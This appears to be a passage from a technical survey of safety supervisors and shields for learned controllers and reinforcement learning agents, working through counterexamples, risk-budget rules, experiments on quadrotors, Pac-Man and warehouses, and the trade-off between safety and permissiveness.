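According to the theorem, a supervisor that applies both checks at every step keeps the violation probability over the horizon at or below η, whatever the primary controller proposes. A small case with an exact model, a horizon of two steps and η = 0.1 is enough to test this by hand. The primary controller's first proposal cannot cause an immediate violation. It leads with equal probability to state A, where the minimum risk is 0, or to state B, where it is 0.2. A different first action would have carried no risk.

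| State | Proposal | Estimate | Decision | Risk from this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to A or B | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | accept | see A and B |
| A | an action with risk 0.1 | 0.1 | accept | 0.1 |
| B | any action | at least 0.2 | reject | 0.2, from the advisor |

Although the supervisor followed the published rule at every step, the total violation probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, which is 1.5 times η.

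The rule allowed the primary controller to use the same tolerance twice. The first estimate was only 0.1 because it was calculated as if the advisor would take over in A and run no risk there. When the plant reaches A, the primary controller adds a risk of 0.1, but nothing lowers the risk in B to compensate. S also doesn't reflect the risk taken in the first step, because neither A nor B is a violation and that step's survival probability is therefore 1.

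The error is in the last step of the proof. Zhong and colleagues bound the total risk using the worst history, then state that the supervisor keeps the estimate within η for all histories. The rule guarantees this only when the supervisor accepts a proposal. In B, the supervisor rejects the proposal, but the advisor's own action also has an estimate of 0.2, and no safer action is available.

Zhong's thesis states the theorem with no condition that would exclude this case. In their 2022 study of games against an opponent, Zhong and colleagues remark that the limit is achievable whenever η is at least as high as the bound on the advisor's own risk. The example meets that condition, because the advisor alone would have had zero risk. The example also disproves the theorem for games, because games include the case where the opponent's moves have no effect, and the proof for games makes the same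 claim about all histories.

The simulations remain valid, since they measured the violation rate directly, but they cover only the controllers that Zhong and colleagues tried. The theorem was meant to cover every other controller, including one whose developers retrain it after the safety assessment. A controller can exceed η without being malicious, just by taking a gamble with unequal outcomes and then using up the tolerance again when the gamble goes well.

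### A stricter rule

Three changes are enough to restore the guarantee for an exact model. Let s be the chance that the proposed action causes no immediate violation.

1. The run starts only if the minimum risk of the starting state is at most η.
2. The supervisor accepts an action only if S × s × (1 − V(n, x′)) ≥ 1 − η for every non-violating state x′ that could follow.
3. After the first rejection, the advisor keeps control until the end of the horizon.

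The stricter rule applies the limit to each next state rather than to the average over them, as the published rule does. In the example, B fails because 1 × 1 × 0.8 is less than 0.9. The supervisor therefore rejects the first proposal, and the advisor takes the risk-free action.

To see why the rule works in general, consider any non-violating state that the plant reaches no later than the first rejection. The chance of surviving from there to the end of the horizon is at least (1 − η)/S. The proof starts at the end and works backwards:

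- At the end of the horizon, the chance of survival is 1. The last acceptance required S to be at least 1 − η, so (1 − η)/S is at most 1.
- At the first rejection, the advisor survives with probability 1 − V. The previous acceptance, or the starting condition if there was none, has already ensured that this is at least (1 − η)/S.
- At an acceptance, the plant survives the next step with probability s and then has a chance of at least (1 − η)/(S × s). The product is (1 − η)/S.

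S starts at 1, so the whole run satisfies the safety specification with probability at least 1 − η. This bound holds however the primary controller chooses its proposals.

Without the third change, the same problem returns. Suppose the gamble between A and B is the only action available at the start, so the minimum risk is exactly 0.1. The supervisor rejects the primary controller's proposal because of B, and the advisor takes the same action because it has no other. If the primary controller could resume in A with an action of risk 0.1, the total risk would again be 0.15.

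These changes make the rule much less permissive. Suppose an action leads to a perfectly safe state with probability 0.99 and to B with probability 0.01. Its expected minimum risk is 0.002, but the stricter rule rejects it at η = 0.1 because B is possible.

Normally distributed noise makes this worse, because it gives every cell of the finite model some chance of coming next, including cells from which a violation is almost certain. The rule, if applied literally, would then reject practically every proposal. A designer can avoid this by counting very unlikely next states as violations when calculating s, which leaves the proof unchanged. For the motor, setting aside half of η for this purpose allows a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per step. That is enough to cover every random jump of more than 0.06 in speed or current, so the supervisor would have to examine only the cells near the predicted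 state.

Permanent loss of control is harder to avoid. If the first rejection in the motor's run came when the target dropped at step 10,000, the acceptance rate would fall from 84.73% to about 48%. An earlier rejection by the match check, perhaps of a harmless voltage, would lower the rate further. Early Simplex designs also had this drawback.

### A quadrotor with an opponent

Zhong, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe AI*, applied the architecture to a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that follows a vehicle on the ground. They treat the north and east directions separately. In each direction, the state is the quadrotor's position and speed relative to the vehicle, and the supervisor acts every 0.1 seconds for one minute, or 600 steps. The quadrotor must stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle in both directions, with η = 0.01 for each.

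An additional rule limits sudden outward movements in the north direction. Whenever the quadrotor is within 0.3 metres, it must be within 0.4 metres at the next step and within 0.45 metres at the step after that. An automaton with five memory states tracks this rule.

Noise has a known distribution in this model, but the vehicle's driving does not. Zhong and colleagues therefore treat the vehicle as an opponent that chooses its acceleration w after the quadrotor has chosen u, and always in the most harmful way. For an exact model, the recursion becomes

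V(n+1, x) = min over u of max over w of Σ T(x′|x,u,w) · V(n, x′).

Suppose holding course has a risk of 0.001 if the vehicle drives on and 0.02 if it brakes, while slowing down has risks of 0.004 and 0.006 in the same two cases. The advisor slows down because the worst-case risk of slowing down is 0.006, compared with 0.02 for holding course. It would slow down even if the vehicle had never braked before.

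This caution has a physical basis. The vehicle can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s², so it could move half a metre away in about 1.3 seconds if the quadrotor did not react. The quadrotor can accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s², which is enough to respond unless it starts near the limit and is moving outwards fast.

The supervisor uses the worst case for past steps as well as future ones. For each past step, it takes the lowest survival probability over all the moves the vehicle could have made, even though it has since measured the actual move. S therefore falls because of manoeuvres the vehicle never made. This is cautious, but it uses up the tolerance sooner.

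The finite model has 2,001 states, with 25 actions for the quadrotor and 12 for the vehicle. Computing the advisor took about 1.2 hours for the east direction and 5.2 hours for the north, where the extra memory states require more computation.

### Results in simulation and on the test-bed

The 2022 study tested the same design in simulation with a random controller and a randomly moving vehicle. The 2023 study used a neural network, and its vehicle followed a cloverleaf route. Each pair of acceptance rates lists the east direction first.

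| Test | Primary controller | Acceptance rate | Safe runs with Safe-visor | Safe runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 100,000 runs (2022) | random | 70.51%, 70.03% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulation, 10,000 runs (2023) | neural network | 92.75%, 92.40% | 100% | 100% |
| Physical test-bed | neural network | 2.50%, 8.00% | 100% | 0% |

In the 2023 simulation, the network stayed within the limits in every run without any help. The supervisor still rejected more than 7% of its proposals, or about 44 of the 600 in each direction. Zhong and colleagues attribute these rejections to the protection against a hostile vehicle. The interruptions are a small drawback if a vehicle might really behave that way. However, neither simulation tested this protection, because a worst-case driving strategy is difficult to design and so no hostile vehicle was included.

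On the test-bed, a motion-capture system measured the quadrotor's position and speed. The network set a target position and speed, and a simple controller converted them into an acceleration for the supervisor to check. The quadrotor left the permitted region without the architecture and stayed inside with it, but the supervisor rejected nearly all of the network's proposals.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network performed worse on the real quadrotor because its training simulation did not match the physical system. They had left noise and disturbances out of the training because including them made convergence difficult. Computing time was not the problem, since the supervisor took about 4 of the available 100 milliseconds on average.

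The test-bed percentages probably come from very few flights. Acceptance rates of 2.50% and 8.00% are exactly 15 and 48 of the 600 steps in a single one-minute flight, and the 2022 paper reports the same two rates but no percentage of safe runs for the test-bed. The flights show that the switching works on a real aircraft, but they cannot confirm a violation probability of 0.01, because even a system that failed in half of its flights would pass a single test half of the time.

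### What a low acceptance rate means for the task

The advisor supplied 97.5% of the commands in the east direction and 92% in the north. This did little harm to the task in this experiment, because following the vehicle is almost the same as staying within half a metre of it. The advisor's table could therefore replace the network for most of the task.

Few tasks overlap so closely with their safety specification. If the quadrotor had to deliver a parcel and the specification only required it to avoid buildings, an advisor in control 97.5% of the time would keep the aircraft safe but probably never deliver the parcel. The supervisor accepted only 15 of the network's 600 commands, so Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that the network "can still be employed" under the architecture is true only in a narrow sense.

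The acceptance rate can overstate how much of the task the primary controller performs, because most manoeuvres need several commands in a row. If the supervisor accepted each command independently, a one-second manoeuvre of ten commands would run uninterrupted about 45% of the time at the simulated rate of 92.4%. At 8%, three consecutive commands would all be accepted only about once in 2,000 attempts. Real rejections tend to cluster, which leaves longer stretches free, so it would be useful to report the length of uninterrupted control alongside the acceptance rate.

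Poor proposals may not be the only cause of the low rate. In simulation, the supervisor accepted about 70% of random commands, far more than it accepted from a trained network on the test-bed. The comparison is imperfect, because random commands tend to cancel out while a badly matched network may push steadily in one direction. But if a few risky steps early in the flight made S fall below 0.99, the supervisor would have rejected every command for the rest of the minute, including safe ones. The match check may also have failed often, and the finite model covers relative speeds only up to 0.4 m/s.

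Each cause has a different remedy. A poor network needs retraining with realistic noise, perhaps with a penalty for rejected proposals, as in the Neural Simplex experiments. If the match check causes most rejections, the model needs a finer grid or a wider range of speeds. If S runs out early, the designer can start from a safer state, replace the worst-case vehicle with a realistic one, or accept a higher η. Recording when each rejection occurred and which check caused it would show which remedy to try.

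## Shields for reinforcement learning agents

A shield can leave the choice of action to the primary controller, here a reinforcement learning agent, instead of handing control to a separate advisor. Like a safety advisor, the shield uses the minimum risk, but only to work out which actions are safe enough. The agent then chooses among those actions to maximise its reward.

A shield matters most during training, because an agent learns by exploring, or trying actions whose results it does not yet know, and so is most dangerous before it has learned anything. The shield can be active from the first episode (a single run from start to finish).

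### Blocking every possible violation

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks every action after which a violation might become unavoidable, however unlikely that is. The designer supplies the safety specification as an automaton and a coarse model that lists the possible outcomes of each action without their probabilities. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a game against the environment. The software first marks all violating states. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. An action is safe if all its possible next states are unmarked.

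Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so when the tank runs low the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these limits, the agent can learn which levels save energy. The shield needs no model of the heater, because the heater cannot cause a violation.

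Listing every possible next state is much harder for a plant with continuous states. The method in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* estimates the list by simulating a few evenly spaced starting points in each grid cell. For a ball that a player must keep bouncing, this took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a reachability tool that covers every starting point. A random agent then completed a million episodes under the sampled shield without a violation, but the same test found a violation when the shield used a coarser grid and fewer starting points. A sampled shield is therefore not proven safe, and its safety depends on how well engineers test it.

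Könighofer and colleagues note that a preemptive shield, which offers the agent only safe actions, suits several common learning algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield, which corrects the agent's choice, is easier to add to other algorithms because it only overwrites their output. To keep corrections close to the agent's preferences, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, and the shield applies the highest-ranked safe one.

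### A limit relative to the safest action

If every action carries some risk, a shield that tolerates none has nothing to offer. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. For every action u, they compute R(u), the violation probability if the agent takes u now and follows the safest policy afterwards. The Safe-visor supervisor uses the same quantity in its risk check. The smallest R(u) is the minimum risk V*, and an action passes if

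δ × R(u) ≤ V*.

Here δ is a tuning factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ in Safe-visor. For δ above 0, the test allows risks up to V*/δ, so if V* = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, an action may have a risk of up to 0.02. The test allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and every action when δ = 0.

The safest action always passes, so the agent always has at least one action available. This is the main advantage over a fixed limit on R(u), which Könighofer and colleagues use in their later work. The table compares the two approaches.

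| Minimum risk V* | Highest risk allowed with δ = 0.5 | Highest risk allowed with a fixed limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no action passes |

The relative test is strictest where there is least danger, which is the opposite of what most designers would want. In the earlier example with the actions "fast", "slow" and "stop", stopping has no risk, so V* = 0 and the agent may only stop, for any δ > 0. A fixed limit of 0.02 would also allow "slow". Where the danger is greater, the relative test allows the agent to double a risk of 0.3.

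Jansen and colleagues allow δ to vary between states, which helps in dangerous states, but when V* = 0, any δ above 0 blocks even actions with a tiny risk. A fixed limit with a fallback seems the better default. If no action meets the limit, the shield can allow only the safest one, an option Könighofer and colleagues also mention. Neither test caps the total risk of a run, because the agent can take the permitted extra risk at every step.

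### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and violates the safety specification if a ghost catches it. To predict the ghosts, the team watched them in small mazes and counted their moves for different relative positions of the player. The accuracy of the shield's calculations is limited by the accuracy of these counts. For example, if a ghost turned left 30 times out of 40 when the player was close by to the north, the model would give that move a probability of 0.75.

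The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because each dot can be present or absent. Dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so leaving them out of the safety model reduces the number to about 10¹². The shield also looks only ten steps ahead, and the software handles each of the player's decisions separately, so a single calculation involves about a million states.

The agent earned 10 points per dot, lost 1 per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when caught. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

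| Maze and ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

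The shield raised the score in every maze. In the largest one, the player must have collected more than 80 dots per game on average to reach 340 points despite being caught.

The safety results are weaker than the scores suggest. A game ends only when the player clears the maze or a ghost catches it, so every game the player did not win was a violation. With the shield, ghosts still caught the player in 16% of games in the smallest maze, 60% in the next, 93% in the third and nearly all in the largest. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot prevent three or four ghosts from surrounding the player.

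Another simplification may have contributed. The software computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results, so risks of 0.1 and 0.2 become 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. If one ghost enters the player's corridor from each end, the player could escape either ghost alone, so the separate risks and the combined figure are all close to zero, even though running from one ghost leads straight to the other.

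The warehouse test used a simulated fork-lift truck that collects packages and takes them to an exit while other trucks move around it. The rewards were similar, with 20 points for loading or delivering a package, and an episode ended with a complete delivery or a collision. The shield operated only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest.

| Crossings with the shield | Average score | Episodes completed | Episodes with a collision |
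|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | −28 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% | 41% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% | 29% |

Protecting a few busy places prevented most collisions. Shielding more than eight crossings made little further difference, so most of the remaining 29% probably came from risks the shield underestimated or allowed.

Jansen and colleagues conclude that shielded agents need "orders of magnitude fewer episodes" to learn. The averages do not establish this because the shield was active throughout, so they combine the effects of the agent's learning and the shield's interventions. The agents were also very simple. The Pac-Man agent's inputs were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. A more capable agent could learn to look further ahead and might gain less from the shield.

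### What an agent learns from corrections

When a post-posed shield corrects an action, the training program must decide which action to credit with the result. Suppose the agent proposes "fast", the shield applies "slow", and the plant returns a reward of 6. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to update the agent.

- The program credits "slow" with 6 and gives "fast" a punishment, say −10. The agent learns to prefer "slow".
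- The program credits "fast" with 6 as well. The agent learns that proposing "fast" is as good as proposing "slow", which is true as long as the shield is there.

If engineers remove the shield, the second agent may well go fast, because it has not learned in training that this is dangerous. The first agent is safer but not guaranteed to be safe, since it may not have met every dangerous situation in training or may have generalised wrongly from those it did meet. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield active after training in both cases. In the pendulum experiment with Neural Simplex, only the networks trained with a penalty could work without the backup.

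A preemptive shield leaves a similar gap because the agent never tries the blocked actions. Its estimates for them stay at their starting values or, in a neural network, reflect what it has learned about other actions. Either could make a dangerous action look attractive once it becomes available.

Punishment can also hurt the agent's performance while the shield is active. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot in a 15 × 9 grid had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment for corrections found the best path; the others settled for a worse one. Punishment is therefore useful if engineers may later remove the shield, but it can be counterproductive if the shield will stay.

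A shielded agent can still find the best policy among the safe ones. The shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on every Markov decision process also converges on this one. This holds only if the agent can observe any memory the shield uses, such as the time since a valve last moved, and the shield's rule stays the same over time. Jansen and colleagues did not meet the second condition in their experiments, because they lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress and restored it afterwards.

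### Shielding from the start or only after training

An agent trained without a shield may perform poorly when one is added later, though this approach is convenient, especially in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* compares adding the shield after training with using it during training, on a simulated car that must follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. A lower cost means better performance.

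| When the shield was added | How it chose among safe replacements | Average cost | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | the agent chose | 6,912 | none |
| After training | at random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| After training | to minimise interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| After training | to minimise cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| After training | by the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |

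Training with the shield reduced the cost by 39% compared with adding it later and choosing replacements at random. The best replacement rule reduced it by only 5%. An agent trained without the shield can come to rely on manoeuvres that the shield later interrupts, and each interruption may leave it somewhere its plan no longer works. An agent trained with the shield learns the best way to drive within the limits. Minimising interventions gave the highest cost, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of task performance.

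The same experiments included unshielded agents that received a penalty of up to 1,000 for each violation during training. Larger penalties reduced violations but did not reliably eliminate them.

Könighofer and colleagues tested learning speed with a simulated delivery drone. In their first experiment, a second drone could try to collide with it, and the shield was built on the assumption that it would. The shielded agent never violated the specification and learned the task much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually earned a similar reward but only after many collisions. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield in effect handled that part before learning began.

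The second experiment had no opponent, but wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course in each cell. The shield assessed risk over the next 20 steps against a fixed limit. With a limit of 0, the drone took a long detour around a building and earned less reward. With limits of 0.03 and 0.05, it flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than the unshielded drone. It also learned faster and earned more reward with these limits than with no shield or a limit of 0.

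A shield speeds up learning when it rules out actions that would end in failure, but it can slow learning if it also rules out useful ones. Könighofer and colleagues add that visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise. This is a reason to allow some violations in a simulator, provided the agent also trains with the shield it will have when deployed.

### Reweighting actions instead of blocking them

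A shield that only accepts or blocks actions must do one or the other even when sensor readings are uncertain. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead makes the agent less likely to choose actions that are probably unsafe. The designer writes logical rules, for example that moving into a pedestrian's cell is unsafe. Sensors or a neural network supply the probability that a pedestrian is there, and a program combines this with the rules to compute P(safe|x,u), the probability that action u is safe in state x.

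If π(u|x) is the agent's own probability of choosing u, the shield changes it to

π⁺(u|x) = P(safe|x,u) · π(u|x) / Σ P(safe|x,v) · π(v|x), where the sum runs over all actions v.

Suppose a camera puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.8 on the left and 0.1 straight ahead.

| Action | Agent's probability | Probability of being safe | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
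| straight on | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| stop | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.49, the agent's original chance of acting safely. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new probabilities, which raise the chance of a safe action to about 0.75.

This design does not need a model of how the environment changes, because it uses the rules to judge only the next action. It also makes training easier, because the new probabilities change smoothly with the agent's own, so the training algorithm can calculate how each adjustment to the network would affect the shielded behaviour. Yang and colleagues say that this gives convergence guarantees that rejection-based shields lack in deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks).

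However, reweighting sets no upper limit on risk. In the example, the agent still turns left about a quarter of the time. If its original probabilities were 0.999 for left and 0.001 for stop, it would still turn left 99.5% of the time after reweighting. The method also barely distinguishes between small risks. An agent that was equally likely to choose "fast", "slow" and "stop", with risks of 0.05, 0.01 and 0, would still go fast 32% of the time. Reweighting can guide an agent towards safer behaviour during training, but a plant with a strict risk tolerance also needs a shield that can block actions.

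### Shielding several steps at once

Judging only the next action also misses dangers that take several steps to develop. A car may accelerate safely towards a green light and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to options, which are fixed routines of several actions, such as driving to the next junction. The agent chooses among options, which the shield reweights by the probability that each will finish safely.

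An option's safety is the expected product of the safety probabilities of its steps. Ten steps with a probability of 0.99 each, for example, give 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Calculating this in advance would require a model of the environment, so a second program, the critic, learns it from experience. After each step, the critic computes a target:

target = P(safe|x,u) × [β + (1 − β) × estimate for the next state].

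Here β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. Suppose the step is safe with probability 0.98, the option will continue, and the critic's estimate for the next state is 0.90. The target is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882. If the critic's old estimate for the current state was 0.95 and the update moves that estimate a tenth of the way to the target, the new estimate is about 0.943. Over many runs, the estimates at the start of an option come to reflect dangers near its end.

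Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a goal, and in half of the episodes pedestrians near a school made the shortest route unsafe. The large map also had a military zone that was always off limits. On the smaller stochastic map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could not rely on stopping or turning at the last moment. The researchers trained each method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

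| Map | Alternative method | Reduction in violations, critic learned during training | Reduction in violations, critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | options with no shield | 87% | nearly all |
| Large | options with a self-adjusting penalty | 83% | nearly all |
| Stochastic | options with a self-adjusting penalty | 80% | 99% |
| Stochastic | options with a fixed penalty | 79% | 99% |
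| Stochastic | one-step logic shield | 75% | 98% |

The new method also learned to reach the goal quickly on both maps. On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned the task. Agents trained with fixed penalties also failed to find the goal there, at every penalty tested from 0.1 to 1, where the reward for reaching the goal was 1.

The figures for the critic trained beforehand are less useful as a guide to learning on a real plant, because that critic needs experience of dangerous options as well as safe ones, and gathering it could cause violations. A critic that learns during training still leaves a substantial number of violations. In tuning runs on the large map, training with the self-adjusting penalty produced about 770, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130.

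The estimate covers an option only until it ends, so an option can score well even if it leads the agent to a junction where every further option is dangerous. The minimum risk V* would count that danger if it lay within the horizon. The tests also used correct rules and noise-free sensors, so they did not show how the method handles uncertain observations, the original reason for using probabilities in the logic.

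## Whether step-by-step checks can cap the total probability of violation

A shield that checks each action separately can approve two actions that together exceed the tolerated violation probability, η. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent chooses between a cautious action with no immediate risk and a risky action with a 0.1 chance of violation. The third step has a 0.1 chance of violation whatever the agent does. The limit is η = 0.2.

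| Actions in the first two steps | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| both cautious | 0.1 |
| one risky, one cautious | 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 |
| both risky | 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 |

A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows any action with up to twice the minimum risk. At the first step, the minimum risk is 0.1 and the risky action has a risk of 0.19 if the agent is cautious afterwards, so the shield allows it. If the plant survives, the risks at the second step are the same, so the shield allows the risky action again. Taking it both times brings the total risk to 0.271, more than twice the minimum. A fixed limit of 0.2 on each action's risk fails in the same way, because the risky action's risk is 0.19 at both steps.

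Könighofer and colleagues knew of this problem when they chose to check each action separately. They considered banning risky actions altogether, but in other models this can leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist. They also considered counting past risks, but this tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and it restricts an agent because of dangers it has already survived. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ignores accumulated risk to keep the computation manageable.

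In the three-step example, a shield with a little memory solves the problem by blocking the risky action at the second step if the agent already took it at the first. Memory is not enough when the plant can randomly follow different paths.

### Two aims and why they conflict

Heck and colleagues define two aims for a shield:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the violation probability with the shield active is at most η.
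- **Permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already meets the limit without help, the shield never changes any of its choices.

A policy includes what the agent would do in states that a particular run never reaches.

When η = 0, the classical shield, which allows only actions that leave the minimum risk unchanged, achieves both aims. It works because a policy's violation probability is a weighted average of the risks on its different paths. No risk can be negative, so the average is zero only if every risk is zero, and the shield can check each path separately.

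When the limit η is above zero, a high risk on one path can be acceptable if the risk on another is low. Heck and colleagues use a five-state model with η = 0.5 to show that, in that case, no shield can achieve both aims in every model. From the starting state, the plant moves left or right with equal probability. On either side, the agent chooses between a harmless action, which ends the run safely, and a harmful one, which always causes a violation.

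| Action on the left | Action on the right | Violation probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | 0 | yes |
| harmful | harmless | 0.5 | yes |
| harmless | harmful | 0.5 | yes |
| harmful | harmful | 1 | no |

A permissive shield must leave the policy in the second row alone, so it must allow the harmful action on the left. It must also leave the policy in the third row alone, so it must allow the harmful action on the right. Suppose the agent follows the fourth policy. If the plant goes left, the shield receives the same information as it would under the second policy, namely that the plant went left and the agent proposes the harmful action, so it allows the action. The same happens on the right, where the information matches the third policy. The shield is therefore not safe, because it allows a policy that always ends in a violation.

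A more sophisticated shield cannot solve this problem, because the run does not contain the information it would need. Whether the harmful action is acceptable on the left branch depends on what the agent would have done on the right branch, which the plant never reached. Safe-visor's published rule failed the two-branch test for the same reason.

The proof works for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, for example, the start could lead left with probability 0.05, right with probability 0.05, straight to a violation with probability 0.05 and otherwise to safety. One harmful action then brings the total probability of violation to exactly 0.1, and two bring it to 0.15.

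### Telling the shield about the other paths

The theorem applies to shields that receive only the history and the current choice. If the agent also supplies information about its plans, the conflict can disappear. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent submits each action with a risk budget for every possible next state.

In the five-state example, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right. The average is 0.5, which is within the limit, so the shield would allow the harmful action on the left and block it on the right. An agent with the opposite plan would submit the opposite budgets. An agent that planned the harmful action on both sides would need a budget of 1 on each, and the shield would reject those budgets at the start because their average of 1 exceeds the limit.

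*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds safety information to the model's states. If the model is finite and its safety-relevant behaviour is known, the method guarantees that the limit holds throughout training and still allows the safe policy with the highest reward.

These designs suit agents trained together with the shield. An already trained network or a pilot does not supply risk budgets, so the designer has to partly give up one aim.

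### The optimistic shield

One option is to keep the shield permissive and accept weaker safety. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes that the agent would take the safest actions on every path except the one the plant is following.

To apply this assumption, the shield tracks the extra risk of each choice, R − V*, which is the amount by which the choice's risk exceeds the minimum risk of the state. The shield multiplies each extra risk by the probability of having reached that point and adds up the results along the path so far. Heck and colleagues call this sum the incurred risk. The shield allows a choice as long as the sum stays within η minus the minimum risk of the starting state.

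In the earlier three-step example, suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the first step to choose between the risky and the cautious action. The minimum risk is 0.1, so the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The risk of the coin toss is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. Its incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the shield allows it.

Suppose the agent always takes the risky action at the second step. Its extra risk there is 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, and the shield's calculation depends on how the coin fell:

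| First action | Probability of reaching the second step this way | Added to the account | Incurred risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| risky | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.0405 | 0.0855 |
| cautious | 0.5 | 0.0450 | 0.0900 |

Both sums are below 0.1, so the shield allows the risky action in either case. But the policy's total violation probability over both paths is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.2305, which is above the limit of 0.2. This happens because the shield compares only one path's share with a budget meant for all paths.

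The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, because if the extra risk over all paths is within the budget, the part on any single path is too.

The overshoot can be much larger than in this example. In the five-state model, the optimistic shield allows the harmful action on both sides, and the violation probability is 1. If the plant could randomly take any of 100 equally likely branches, each with a harmful action available, the shield would allow all 100 harmful actions even at η = 0.01. In a noisy plant, every path soon becomes very unlikely, so the shield's calculation gives new risks almost no weight. The optimistic shield is therefore weakest in the random environments where engineers want probabilistic limits.

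It still guarantees that the choices on the observed path are always consistent with some safe policy. Heck and colleagues compare this to presuming the agent innocent until proven guilty. A δ-shield does not guarantee even this in general.

### The pessimistic shield

The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would take the most dangerous action possible on every other path and at every later step. It allows a choice only once the agent has behaved safely enough to keep the total within η under that assumption.

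In the three-step example, the highest possible violation probability is 0.271. The agent must bring this down to 0.2, so it needs what Heck and colleagues call an incurred safety of at least 0.071. After the coin toss, the worst possible total is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is then 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, which is below 0.071, so the shield blocks the coin toss and applies the cautious action.

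That replacement reduces the worst possible total to 0.19. The incurred safety is now 0.081, and the shield allows any action at the second step. An agent that took the risky first action with probability at most about 12% would also have passed.

Whether the intervention was necessary depends on what the agent would have done next. If the agent had followed the coin toss with a risky second step, the total probability of violation would have been 0.2305. With a cautious second step, it would have been 0.145, and the shield would have interrupted a safe policy unnecessarily. The shield always keeps the total within the limit, but it can block any behaviour that might still turn out to be unsafe.

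### Fixed budgets for each step

A shield can also cap the total without remembering the path if the designer divides the tolerance among the steps in advance. If the extra risk of every allowed choice at a step is within that step's budget, so is the average extra risk over all paths, whatever the agent does. The total violation probability is therefore at most the minimum risk at the start plus the sum of the budgets. *RECREG* (2026) bases a safety guarantee on step budgets that add up to no more than the limit.

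Step-by-step checks can cap the total probability of violation, but if every step gets an equal risk budget, each budget becomes tiny in a long run. If the plant has no unavoidable risk, dividing a total of η = 0.01 equally among 600 steps leaves about 0.000017 for each. The checks would then block a manoeuvre with a risk of 0.001, even if it were the only risky moment in the 600 steps. Unequal budgets help only if the designer knows in advance when the agent will need them.

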